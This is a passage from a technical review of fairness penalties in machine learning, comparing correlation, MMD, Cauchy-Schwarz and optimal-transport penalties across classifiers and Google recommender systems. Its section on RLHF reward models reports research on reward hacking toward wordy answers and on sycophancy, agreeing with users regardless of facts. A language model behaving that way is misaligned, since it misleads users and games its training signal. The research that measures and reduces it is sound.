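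They prove that the gap disappears if the representation also determines the true label. That is impossible when the groups have different shares of positive labels, because the codes would then have to differ between groups too. They therefore bound the error for representations that are similar across groups and nearly determine the label. Their bounds use total variation distance, which reflects how well the best possible classifier could tell the groups apart, but their training penalty uses MMD, which can be much smaller. In the example where everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, total variation is 1, the maximum, while MMD is 0.14.

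If the labels are known, the developer can compare groups within each label instead. Jung and colleagues do this to repair an unfair image classifier without discarding what it has learned. They train a second network, the student, with the same architecture as the original, the teacher. For each label, an MMD penalty on the last layer before the output pulls the student's features for every group towards the teacher's features averaged over all groups. The averaging is meant to remove features specific to one group and keep useful shared ones. In tests on altered object photographs, faces labelled by age and CelebA, theirs was the only method compared that always improved on the teacher in both accuracy and fairness.

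A strong penalty on representations can also destroy useful information. In a test with artificial data, Chevalley and colleagues generated a label and a group from two independent coin flips. Three features contained the label, the group or both, plus random noise. At the highest penalty weight, a classifier using the learned representation could guess the group only 50% of the time and the label only 54.2% of the time. Most of the loss in label accuracy came from the training method, because the first feature depends only on the label and would alone allow 69% accuracy with no information about the group. Chevalley and colleagues attribute the loss to a strong correlation between label and group, but their equations make the two independent.

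### Reward models for language models

A similar problem arises when developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those choices to score answers, and the language model is trained to earn high scores. People often prefer longer answers, so the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model then becomes wordy. Here, answer length corresponds to the group attribute.

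*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Both help predict people's choices. A penalty on the absolute correlation between the quality score and the number of tokens (word fragments) pushes length out of the quality output, and a second term pushes it into the length output. Only the quality output is then used to train the language model. Kendall's τ between length and reward, which measures how closely the two rankings agree, fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy on held-out choices fell from 70.1% to 69.2%.

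Although the correlation was near zero, the penalised model still tended to favour the longer answer in a pair. When people had chosen the longer answer, the model agreed with them 82.4% of the time, down from 86.8% before the penalty. When they had chosen the shorter one, it agreed 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3%. Since people chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, these rates imply that the model favoured the longer answer in roughly 73% of pairs, down from 78%. The preference may remain because the penalty compares answers to different prompts, while people choose between two answers to the same prompt.

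*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers into bins by an unwanted attribute, such as length, and uses the sum of the MMDs between every pair of bins as a penalty. The paper defines the penalty on the model's internal representation but writes the final objective with the rewards themselves. An unconditional version compares all answers, as in demographic parity. A conditional version compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones, as in equalized odds.

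One experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. Its dataset was constructed so that the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the better answer 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. With 50 answers sampled per test prompt, the share of prompts for which all 50 were sycophantic was 92.67% with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. The unconditional penalty may have done worse than the conditional one because it conflicts with the data, in which answers with the phrase were better on average.

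The unconditional penalty did better when the training data were film reviews in which particular topics went with positive labels. Average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from 73.9% to 57.6% with the conditional penalty and rose to 88.0% with the unconditional one.

One test of discrimination by gender, race and age used demographic terms grouped into 60 bins. The average discrimination score, where lower is better, fell from 0.121 to 0.058 with the unconditional penalty and to 0.084 with the conditional one. Some scores rose, including the one for implicit gender bias, which went from 0.181 to 0.264 with the conditional penalty.

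Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, criticise both correlation and MMD penalties. Correlation captures only linear dependence, a limitation that *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also finds in most earlier work on length. Li, Cheng and colleagues argue that MMD may constrain the model too much and give similar scores to answers that differ in quality. Wang and colleagues' published penalty matches bins of the unwanted attribute, and its conditional version keeps chosen and rejected answers apart. Li, Cheng and colleagues instead describe it as matching chosen answers to rejected ones, which would defeat the purpose of a reward model. Their objection that MMD may constrain the model too much is stronger against the unconditional version when an attribute such as length is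 associated with quality.

Their alternative penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the attribute and the model's internal representation. It reduced the correlation between length and reward only from 0.533 to 0.468, but language models trained with it scored higher on average across nine benchmarks. They did not compare it with the two-output model or the MMD penalty.

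## Experiments that compare the penalties

Prost and colleagues tested the correlation and MMD penalties side by side on Adult, with sex as the group attribute. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units on batches of 256 people. Without a penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate and had a false positive rate gap of 0.12, or 12 percentage points. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the starting gap as 0.14.)

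They then trained the network with a correlation penalty, with MMD using a Gaussian kernel, and with MMD using a Laplace kernel, both kernels having a length of 0.1. They tried a range of penalty weights for each version and averaged 20 training runs at every weight. The same weight has a stronger effect with some penalties than with others, so they compared whole curves of accuracy against the gap.

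At small weights, the penalties performed about equally well. At larger weights, they diverged:

| Adult, by sex | Accuracy | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.5% | 0.12 |
| Correlation penalty, smallest gap reached | about 65% | 0.02 |
| MMD penalty | above 83% | below 0.01 |
| Predicting a low income for everyone | about 75% | 0 |

The last row, which is not from the paper, shows a model that predicts a low income for everyone, for comparison. It makes no false positives, so it has no gap. The most heavily penalised correlation model was worse than this on both measures, so its training had probably gone wrong. One possible cause is that correlation divides by the spread of the scores, so a model can reduce it by spreading its scores out, which creates false positives.

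A trivial way to cut the original gap to 0.01 is to keep the unpenalised model's prediction for a random twelfth of people and predict a low income for everyone else. This would be about 76% accurate, compared with more than 83% for MMD.

Correlation probably does worse because it is zero whenever the groups' average scores match, even if their false positive rates differ. Suppose ten men and ten women all have negative labels and the threshold is 0.5. Nine of the men score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, while all the women score 0.18. Both groups average 0.18, so the correlation is zero, but the false positive rate is 10% for men and 0% for women. The squared MMD at a kernel length of 0.1 is 0.87, so MMD would penalize this difference.

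The experiment covers one dataset, one group attribute and one small network. It also gave MMD an advantage, because Prost and colleagues chose the kernel length after studying its effect on the same dataset, while the correlation penalty had no such setting. However, the two kernels gave similar results and any length between 0.1 and 0.5 worked well, so the MMD result does not depend on one particular length.

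### The production classifier

Prost and colleagues also compared the two penalties in a Google classifier that makes an adverse decision about any item scoring above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the classifier caught a fixed share of the true positives. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. Neither penalty affected performance on the main task.

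The paper describes this as a 45% improvement in the ratio. Equal treatment corresponds to a ratio of 1, and MMD removed 57% of the excess above 1 that remained under the correlation penalty. Even with MMD, the protected group's rate of wrong decisions was almost three times the majority's.

MMD did better in the comparison, but we can't tell how much either penalty achieved because Prost and colleagues do not give the ratio without a penalty. They also give no margin of error and omit the underlying rates, which matter because a ratio can fall when the majority's false positive rate rises.

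### The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty

Liu and colleagues proposed a penalty in December 2025 that uses the same three average similarities as MMD. A kernel can represent each score as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, such that the similarity of two scores is the dot product of their arrows. Averaging the arrows of a group's members gives one arrow for the group. MMD is the distance between the tips of the two groups' arrows, while the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty depends only on the angle between them:

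penalty = −2 × ln [ similarity between groups / √(similarity within A × similarity within B) ]

The fraction inside the logarithm is the cosine of the angle. In the example of eight people, with a kernel length of 0.2, it is 0.439 / √(0.393 × 0.763) = 0.80. The angle is therefore about 37 degrees and the penalty is 0.44.

With a Gaussian kernel, the penalty is zero only when the groups' score distributions are identical, as with MMD. The two penalties differ in how they treat groups that are far apart. Suppose everyone in group A has the same score, everyone in group B has the same score, and the two scores are a distance d apart:

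squared MMD = 2 × (1 − exp(−d²/l²))

Cauchy-Schwarz penalty = 2 × d²/l²

If the groups score 0.1 and 0.9 and l is 0.2, the squared MMD is almost exactly 2, its maximum. Small changes in the scores barely affect it, so its gradient is too small to be useful in training. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is 32 and falls steadily as the groups approach each other. For scores of 0.49 and 0.51, however, both penalties are only about 0.02. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty therefore helps when the groups' scores are far apart, but like MMD, it is weak when scores lie close together on either side of the threshold.

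Liu and colleagues give a different reason for preferring the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence. They prove that for normal distributions it is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions, and conclude that it gives a tighter guarantee of fairness. But halving any penalty also makes it smaller, and the developer can undo the change by doubling λ. The inequality also doesn't support a guarantee, because it implies that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is small when the Kullback-Leibler divergence is small, but not the reverse.

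### Results for the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty

Their experiments used four tabular datasets and one of face photographs, each with two group attributes, and averaged ten runs for each method. These are the results for Adult by sex, with both gaps in percentage points:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Gap in positive decision rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
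| Mean score gap | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD on internal representations | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

All five penalties nearly equalised the positive decision rates. Four of them widened the gap in true positive rates, while the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty cut it by almost three quarters. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty gave the smallest gap in true positive rates in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and attribute, but the smallest gap in positive decision rates in only about half of them.

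A model that closes both of these gaps on Adult must have a gap in false positive rates. About 31% of the men in the dataset and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. If a model gives positive decisions to 20% of each sex and correctly identifies 60% of the high earners of each sex, its correct positive decisions go to 18.6% of men and 6.6% of women. The other positive decisions, which go to 1.4% of men and 13.4% of women, are false positives. As a share of the lower earners of each sex, that is a false positive rate of about 2% for men and 15% for women, a gap of the kind that Google's penalties aim to close. The ranking of the penalties therefore depends on which fairness criterion is used.

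The experiment doesn't test the new penalty against MinDiff, which applies MMD to the scores of the true negatives. Liu and colleagues instead applied MMD to the network's internal representations. They also list the weights they tried for the other penalties, such as 15 for Cauchy-Schwarz and 11 for the mean score gap, but none for MMD. MMD's poor results may reflect less tuning.

Their supplementary tests on Adult by sex raise further doubts because the results conflict with the main ones. They measure the kernel's width by σ, where l² = 2σ², and give σ = 10 as an example of the value they used in the main experiments. But when they varied σ, a value of 10 gave a gap in positive decision rates of 20.3 points, larger than the 16.5 points without a penalty. This is expected, because scores lie between 0 and 1 and such a wide kernel gives nearly the same value for every pair of scores. A mean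 score gap of 0.2 would produce a penalty of only about 0.0004.

At σ = 1, the same test gave an accuracy of 24.8%, which a model would get by predicting a high income for everyone. Another test, which compared kernels on the same data, also used σ = 1 but gave 84.7%. Both tests supposedly kept the other settings of the main experiment. Until someone reproduces the results, the large reduction in the true positive rate gap is weak evidence for the new penalty.

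Liu and colleagues also claim that their penalty is less sensitive to its settings than other penalties are. On Adult, raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the gap in positive decision rates from 6.7 to 2.8 points. Doubling the weight to 0.1 widened the gap considerably, so a developer cannot assume that a larger weight gives a fairer model.

### Optimal transport penalties

Optimal transport measures the difference between two groups by the least movement needed to give one group's scores the same distribution as the other's. When each person has a single score, matching the two groups by rank minimizes this movement. In the example of eight people, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in group A each move to 0.45, and 0.8 moves to 0.65. The average distance moved is 0.15.

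If scores lie between 0 and 1, this average, the Wasserstein-1 distance, equals the decision gap averaged over every possible threshold. For the eight people, it is 15 points, although the gap reaches 50 points at some thresholds. Han and colleagues use the same quantity as a fairness metric, called the area between the cumulative distribution curves. Without a penalty, it was 18.4 points for the Adult dataset grouped by sex.

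Training needs the slope of the transport cost, which developers can only estimate from samples. Le (2026), in *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives*, proves that the estimated slopes approach the true ones as the samples grow if the model and the cost of moving a score are both smooth. The squared distance is smooth, but the plain distance has a kink at zero. Le constructs examples with a kinked cost and a kinked model in which the sampled objective keeps developing a false minimum, where training could get stuck. This is a reason to train with the squared distance and report the plain one. But the theorem does not cover the many neural networks whose activation functions have kinks.

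### Benchmarks across many datasets

A comparison on one dataset cannot show which penalty is best in general, so Han and colleagues ran their benchmark on 14 datasets. They used a network with two hidden layers for tabular data and larger networks for images. They compared penalties on the mean score gap, mutual information and HSIC with two adversarial methods and ordinary training. To plot all the datasets together, they expressed each model's accuracy and fairness relative to those of the ordinarily trained model for the same dataset.

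HSIC had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness, doing especially well on tables but falling behind on images. Han and colleagues didn't test MMD, but with two groups HSIC is proportional to the squared MMD. On Adult by sex, the factor is 0.048 if the kernel for the group attribute is a simple product, so their HSIC weights of 50 to 1,000 would correspond to MMD weights of 2.4 to 48. The benchmark therefore indirectly supports Prost and colleagues' finding that comparing whole distributions works better than comparing averages. But Han and colleagues applied HSIC to everyone, to encourage demographic parity, while MinDiff compares only true negatives.

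The weights also show why researchers can't compare penalties at a single λ. Han and colleagues tried weights of 0.2 to 4 for the mean score gap. Liu and colleagues nevertheless set every weight to 0.5 when they compared penalties on four groups defined by sex and race. HSIC would hardly affect training at that weight. Cauchy-Schwarz did best, but it still left a gap of 24.1 points between the highest and lowest positive decision rates, compared with 25.5 to 26.8 for the other penalties.

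The benchmark also shows how much results depend on the data. Accuracies that earlier papers reported for Adult differed by as much as 17 percentage points, far more than the differences between penalties. Han and colleagues blame inconsistencies in how the data was prepared and split into training and test sets. They also judged six of their 14 datasets unsuitable for testing fairness methods, because the gap between groups was too small or varied too much between runs. In one census task, predicting whether a person has moved house, the positive decision rates of men and women differed by 0.18 points without a penalty. The Bank dataset, on which the covariance constraint had done well, had a gap of 10.9 points with a standard deviation of 4.3.

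Larger weights generally gave smaller gaps, except in a test of classifying online comments as toxic. In that test, changing the weight affected the ratio of the groups' positive decision rates, but not the difference between the rates or the area between the curves. Fairness measures varied more than accuracy during training on tabular and image data, so stopping a run slightly earlier or later could change the ranking of two similar methods.

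In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 tabular datasets and combined them with different group attributes to make 136 test cases. They ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression five times on each case, producing 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and rankings changed considerably between test cases. Many of the interventions changed the accuracy and fairness measures by 0.01 or less. For every method, the effect on fairness depended partly on how well a person's other features predicted their group.

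The seven methods included adversarial training but not the covariance, correlation or MMD penalties, so the study can't rank those penalties. It does suggest that a ranking based on only the Adult dataset may not carry over to other data.

### How much tuning changes the result

Ordinary training may look worse than it should if researchers tune only the fairness methods. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this on seven image datasets in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They first trained many ordinary models with different settings and chose the one closest to the best accuracy seen for each group. They then looked for fairness methods that narrowed the accuracy gap without lowering accuracy for either group.

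Most fairness methods did not significantly beat the tuned ordinary model. The choice of optimizer and its learning rate clearly affected both accuracy and fairness, while the network's depth and the batch size mattered less. Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, gave the most dependable improvement. Tan and colleagues criticise Han and colleagues for tuning too little. The same criticism applies to Liu and colleagues, who used one optimizer throughout and fixed the learning rate for each type of data.

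Tan and colleagues included a penalty on the mean score gap but not MMD or correlation. Their standard is also stricter than the one most penalties are designed to meet. A penalty that equalises false positive rates by making the model slightly less accurate for the majority would fail their test, even if it did what the developer wanted.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) found less sensitivity to tuning in its tests of fairness methods on synthetic records, which a program generates with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Trying 25 combinations of settings for each method changed the trade-off between accuracy and fairness only slightly. One of the methods, grid search reduction, already tries a range of fairness weights itself, which leaves the developer less to tune.

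Even when penalties are carefully tuned, they are hard to compare if researchers publish only one model per method. In Liu and colleagues' results, neither HSIC nor the mean score gap penalty was clearly better, because in all ten combinations of dataset and attribute, the method with the smaller gap in positive decision rates also had lower accuracy. On Adult by race, for example, HSIC was 85.0% accurate with a gap of 7.9 points, while the mean score gap penalty was 83.6% accurate with a gap of 2.5 points. With a larger weight, HSIC might have matched or beaten the mean score gap penalty. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) avoids this problem by training each method at several fairness levels, which produces curves like those of Prost and colleagues.

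Random variation between runs can also be larger than the difference between two penalties. On CelebA, where the task was to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive, every penalty reduced accuracy by at least 11 points from 78.1%. With sex as the group attribute, accuracy was 65.1% with Cauchy-Schwarz and 62.5% with MMD, but each had a standard deviation of about 4 points across runs. With ten runs each, the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

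Han and colleagues had found adversarial training hard to control, and later results are mixed. In Liu and colleagues' test on the Adult dataset, it left a gap of 16.3 points between the sexes' positive decision rates, almost the same as with no penalty, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Simson and colleagues found that it tended to rank well across their test cases but often reduced accuracy sharply.

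## Ranking and recommender systems

Most of these benchmarks test classifiers, which compare each score with a threshold. A recommender system chooses the posts, videos, products or jobs that a website shows each user, without a threshold. Usually, retrieval systems first pick hundreds or thousands of relevant items from a catalogue that may hold millions, and a ranking model then scores and sorts them. The user sees only the top of the list, so an item's chance of being seen also depends on the other items' scores.

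False positive rates have no clear meaning in ranking. Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance that a user will click an item, and the user clicks it. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that this prediction is neither positive nor negative on its own. The estimate is 0.4 too low, but the item still tops the list if every other item scores below 0.6. If a hundred other items score 0.7, the user never sees it. A fairness criterion for ranking therefore has to compare scores within one query, meaning a single request by one user.

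They studied a large, unnamed Google recommender and worried that it ranked some groups of items too low. If a social network ranks one demographic group's posts too low, fewer people see them. The group attribute here belongs to the item, not to the user who receives the recommendations.

### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model ranks an item that the user clicked above a relevant item that the user did not click:

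pairwise accuracy = P(score of clicked item > score of unclicked item)

Each pair consists of a clicked item and another item from the same query. The model ranks the pair correctly when the clicked item's score minus the other item's score is positive, so using score differences brings back a threshold, at zero.

Pairwise fairness requires the same accuracy whichever group the clicked item belongs to. Relying on clicks alone could reward clickbait, so Beutel and colleagues compare only clicked items with the same level of later engagement, such as time spent, a purchase or a rating.

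Equal accuracy can still hide a serious problem, which they illustrate with three items from group A and three from group B:

| Clicked item | Ranking, best first | All comparisons | Within the group | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| B1 | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

The clicked item comes fourth in both rankings, and the overall accuracy is 40% in both. But the user who clicked B1 wanted something from group B, and the model ranked every item from group A above B1. Beutel and colleagues therefore also measure within-group accuracy, which covers pairs from the same group, and between-group accuracy, which covers pairs with one item from each group. The overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the number of comparisons. When A1 is the clicked item, the overall accuracy is 2/5 × 0 + 3/5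 × 2/3 = 2/5.

Pairwise accuracy also determines the clicked item's position, which is n − (n − 1) × accuracy in a list of n items, or 6 − 5 × 0.4 = 4 in the example. Beutel and colleagues conclude that under pairwise fairness, clicked items from both groups have the same expected position. Their proof works only if the lists are equally long for both groups. If accuracy is 80% for both, but one group's clicks come from lists of 11 items and the other's from lists of 101, the average positions are 3 and 21.

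Equal prediction errors across groups do not guarantee a fair ranking. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance of a click for every item in one group and 30% for every item in another, and these are the groups' true averages. The mean squared error is 0.21 for both groups, yet the model ranks every item in the first group above every item in the second. The model is also calibrated, meaning that its predicted click rates match the actual ones, so calibration does not guarantee a fair ranking either.

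### Learning preferences from random pairs

The logs of a live recommender are a poor record of what users want. Users can click only on what an earlier model showed them, and they click more on items near the top of a list, whatever those items are. The Google team got around both problems with an experiment on a small share of queries:

1. The system picks two items at random from the relevant items for the query.
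2. It shows them in positions two and three, in random order.
3. If the user clicks one of them, the system records the query, the pair, the clicked item and the engagement that followed.

The items are drawn and ordered at random, so neither is more likely to get the better position and the current ranking model has no influence on which items users can choose between. However, most of these queries produce no click on either item and so add nothing to the data.

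The team can observe engagement only for the clicked item in each pair, not what the user would have done with the other one. The experiment also starts after retrieval. If the retrieval systems leave out a group's items, those items never enter a pair, and the measured accuracy doesn't change. Beutel and colleagues assume that retrieval is fair and call for research on how bias at that stage affects the final ranking.

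### The pairwise penalty

The penalty extends the correlation penalty from single items to pairs. Training computes it in three steps:

1. For each random pair, subtract the unclicked item's score from the clicked item's score. This is the margin, and it is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly.
2. Subtract the unclicked item's group attribute from the clicked item's. The result is 1 if only the clicked item belongs to the subgroup, −1 if only the unclicked item does, and 0 if both items are in the same group.
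3. Compute the correlation between the margin and the group difference across all pairs, and add its absolute value to the main loss.

The main loss still uses the ordinary training data, and only the penalty uses the random pairs. The model can still score one item at a time, as most production recommenders do, so engineers don't need to replace it.

The team balances the pairs so that the clicked item belongs to the subgroup in about half of them. To improve between-group fairness, it keeps only pairs with one item from each group. The group difference is then 1 or −1 equally often, and the correlation becomes:

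correlation = (m₁ − m₀) / (2σ)

Here m₁ is the average margin when the user clicked the subgroup's item, m₀ is the average margin when the user clicked the other item, and σ is the standard deviation of all the margins. The penalty is zero when the model favours the clicked item by the same amount on average in both cases.

Equal average margins do not guarantee equal accuracy, just as equal average scores do not guarantee equal decisions in a classifier. Suppose users clicked the subgroup's item in four pairs, with margins of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, and the other item in four pairs, with margins of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.3. Both averages and the correlation are zero, but the model correctly ranks 75% of the pairs in which users preferred the subgroup's item and only 25% of the others. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not provably achieve pairwise fairness, but they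 chose it because it worked well in practice and was easy to use.

### Results in Google's recommender

The team tested the penalty on a subgroup that made up about 0.2% of items. The team had group labels for only a small percentage of items, so it could not adjust scores by group when serving recommendations. It used half of the random pairs for the penalty and the other half for evaluation. Because the live system and its data were changing constantly, the team reported results for one model picked at random from several it had trained with the penalty.

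Absolute accuracies were too sensitive to publish, so the table shows the percentage by which accuracy for other items exceeded accuracy for subgroup items. An advantage of 35.6% could mean, for example, accuracies of 80% and 59%.

| Advantage of other items | Production model | Model with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Within groups | 14.9% | 16.7% |

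The production model had ranked subgroup items too low against other items at every level of engagement. For the other items, it was also clearly more accurate in between-group pairs than in within-group pairs. Beutel and colleagues infer that it was placing other items above subgroup items partly because of their group. The accuracy gap between the groups was smaller over all pairs, probably because the subgroup made up only 0.2% of items. Nearly all of the other items' comparisons were therefore with each other, and the model was less accurate on those.

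The penalty nearly closed the between-group gap, partly by lowering accuracy for other items. Their accuracy fell to about what it already was in within-group pairs, which suggests that the penalty mostly removed the advantage they got from their group.

The within-group gap grew slightly, but the penalty did not use within-group pairs. The team attributes part of this gap to the subgroup's small size, because its items resemble each other and are harder to rank. When the team removed pairs of very similar items, the production model showed no meaningful difference between the groups.

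Most of the live experiments with penalised models found no change in overall engagement, but this is weak evidence about the penalty's effect on the subgroup. A change that affects 0.2% of items could help or harm them considerably without noticeably changing the average over all items.

### Why the subgroup appeared more often than users clicked it

In pairs with one item from each group, users clicked the subgroup's item less often at nearly every level of engagement, though the split was almost even at high engagement. The production model ranked the subgroup's item first about as often as users clicked it, and the penalised model ranked it first considerably more often.

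Simple arithmetic explains both results. Suppose users prefer the subgroup's item in 30% of pairs, and the model also ranks it first in 30%. The model must then make as many mistakes in the subgroup's favour as against it. If it is right about 85% of the pairs in which users preferred the other item, its mistakes in the subgroup's favour make up 15% of 70%, or 10.5% of all pairs. An equal number of mistakes against the subgroup is 35% of the pairs in which users preferred the subgroup's item, so the model's accuracy on those pairs is 65%. Accuracy is therefore 31% higher for the other items (85% compared with 65%), even though the model ranks each group's items first as often as users prefer them.

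If the model is 80% accurate for both groups, it ranks the subgroup's item first in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of pairs, above the 30% that users prefer. The share falls to 32% at 95% accuracy, but only a perfect model could have equal accuracies and also match the click rate. This is a ranking version of the conflict between equal error rates and calibration. Beutel and colleagues consider the extra exposure a reasonable trade-off because it lets users who want subgroup items find them. They hope that more accurate models will reduce the conflict.

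### MMD on pairs

Seven months after the pairwise paper, Prost and colleagues kept the margins and group differences but replaced the correlation with MMD. The penalty compares the whole distribution of margins when the clicked item is in the subgroup with the distribution when it is not. If the two distributions are identical, pairwise accuracy is equal. For the eight margins in the earlier example, the squared MMD at a kernel length of 0.2 is 0.57, although the correlation is zero.

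The correlation and MMD penalties were tested on a large production recommender at Google that predicts clicks. The fairness gap was measured as the difference in pairwise accuracy between clicked items inside and outside the subgroup, summed over levels of user satisfaction. The correlation penalty reduced this gap by 60%, and MMD reduced the remainder by a further 65%, leaving 14% of the original gap. Live experiments showed a neutral effect on the system's overall performance.

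This matches the result on the Adult dataset, where MMD reached smaller gaps than correlation. But Prost and colleagues report only one result per penalty for the recommender, rather than results across many penalty weights. A heavier correlation penalty might have closed more of the gap, with an unknown loss of performance. The 60% also can't be compared with the earlier fall from 35.6% to 2.6%, because one is based on a sum of differences and the other on a ratio.

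### Constraints and more than two groups

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), also at Google, object in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* that the pairwise penalty of March 2019 has no weight, so the developer cannot choose how much accuracy to give up. Adding a weight λ would be easy, and the general MinDiff loss has one. The objection is stronger with several groups, because each would need its own weight and the developer would have to tune them all by hand.

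Instead, they maximise overall pairwise accuracy while keeping the gap between groups below a set limit, for example 1 percentage point. They solve this with the adjustable multipliers of Cotter and colleagues, so the result is again a set of models from which the system picks one at random.

For K groups, they arrange the accuracies in a table with K rows and K columns. Each entry gives the accuracy when the better item belongs to one group and the worse item to another. A developer can choose which entries should be equal. Their example is a system that ranks restaurants for students who prefer cheap ones. A fair model would rank a cheap French restaurant above an expensive Mexican one as often as it ranked a cheap Mexican restaurant above an expensive French one. A version without labels, analogous to demographic parity, would only require French restaurants to rank above Mexican ones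 as often as the reverse.

Sometimes it makes sense to compare only within groups. Sports fans may rate sports videos reliably, and cooks may rate cooking videos reliably, but few people can say whether a given sports video is better than a given cooking video. The method also handles continuous attributes such as age, by comparing accuracy on pairs in which the older person should rank higher with accuracy on pairs in which the younger person should.

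Narasimhan and colleagues compared their constraint with the fixed penalty on five ranking tasks. The table gives overall pairwise accuracy, followed in brackets by the gap between groups in percentage points.

| Task | Groups | No constraint | Fixed penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated queries | Two artificial groups | 92% (28) | 84% (4) | 86% (1) |
| Matching businesses to searches | Chains and other businesses | 70% (6) | 69% (5) | 68% (0) |
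| Ranking Wikipedia comments by toxicity | Comments with and without the word "gay" | 97% (10) | 95% (1) | 96% (1) |
| Finding experts on a topic | Men and women | 53% (96) | 55% (9) | 54% (10) |
| Ranking US communities by crime | Share of Black residents | 93% (18) | 91% (10) | 81% (4) |

Neither method is always better. On the crime data, the constraint reduced the gap to 4 points but lowered accuracy by 12 points, while the penalty lowered accuracy by 2 points and left a gap of 10. Counting two further tasks that predict a number instead of a ranking, one method was clearly better in four cases, and in three of them it was the constraint. The penalty was better on the expert search, which had only 48 topics. The unconstrained model there used gender as a strong sign of expertise and usually ranked women above men. Both methods raised accuracy on that task by a point or two, probably because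 they stopped the model from overfitting to gender.

These comparisons used the same penalty strength for every task. The crime result suggests that part of the difference comes from the methods making different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, so a penalty with an adjustable weight might have narrowed the gap.

### When the average over users misleads

A group of items can fare worse than another overall and better for every single user. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, illustrate this with orange and blue items and two users, one who visits often and one who visits rarely. The blue items rank higher for both users, yet the orange ones have the better average position, 4.3 against 4.7. These positions produce those averages:

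| Relevant items | Frequent user | Casual user | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 6, 7 | 4.7 |
| Orange | 2, 3 | 8 | 4.3 |

The system has less information about the casual user and ranks everything this user likes too low. Blue items appeal more to casual users, so they rank lower on average. The paper calls this factor performance, which is how well the system separates relevant from irrelevant items for a given user. A second factor, competition, has a similar effect. If one group's items appeal mainly to users with many interests, more relevant items compete for the same few places, and each gets less exposure.

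The paradox also appeared in a live recommender. For a sample of requests, the system boosted a randomly chosen item to a high position. The researchers kept the items that satisfied the user and looked up where the system would have ranked them without the boost. On average, satisfying items from one group received less exposure than those from the other. The researchers then reweighted the data so that both groups had the same mix of users, based on characteristics such as past behaviour. After this correction, the same group received more exposure than the other. In 160 simulated recommenders, the uncorrected gap differed from the true gap per user by 4.0 percentage points on average, and the reweighted estimate by 0.9.

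The pairwise penalty can have the same problem. It compares items within a query, but it averages each group's margins over the users who clicked that group's items, and these may be different kinds of users for each group. The penalty could then raise a group's items for users who already see them more than equally relevant items from other groups. Reweighting before computing the penalty would avoid this, but it may also remove a disparity that matters, since a creator whose audience consists of casual users gets less exposure whatever the reason. As with conditional equality in the policy classifier, the result depends on which characteristics the developer holds constant.

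### Penalties for collaborative filtering

Academic work on fairness in recommendation started with predicted ratings instead of rankings. Collaborative filtering predicts how a user will rate an item from the ratings of other users with similar tastes. A common form is matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and predicts:

rating = (user's numbers · item's numbers) + user's offset + item's offset

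The dot stands for multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. The offsets allow for generous users and popular items.

Kamishima and colleagues penalised the gap between two user groups' average predicted ratings. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, object that tastes often differ between groups, so forcing the averages to be equal may make the recommendations worse. Their running example is a system that recommends university courses. Few women study computer science, so men supply most of the ratings for its courses, and the model may underestimate how much some women would like them.

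"Beyond Parity: Fairness Objectives for Collaborative Filtering" (Yao and Huang, 2017) proposes four penalties on prediction errors, meaning the predicted rating minus the real one. Value unfairness is the absolute difference between women's and men's average errors on each item, averaged over all items. Absolute unfairness ignores the direction of the errors and compares only their size. If a model rates a course half a point too low for women and half a point too high for men, value unfairness for that course is 1 and absolute unfairness is 0. The third penalty counts only underestimates, for cases where missing a good recommendation is worse than getting a bad one. The fourth counts only overestimates, for the opposite case.

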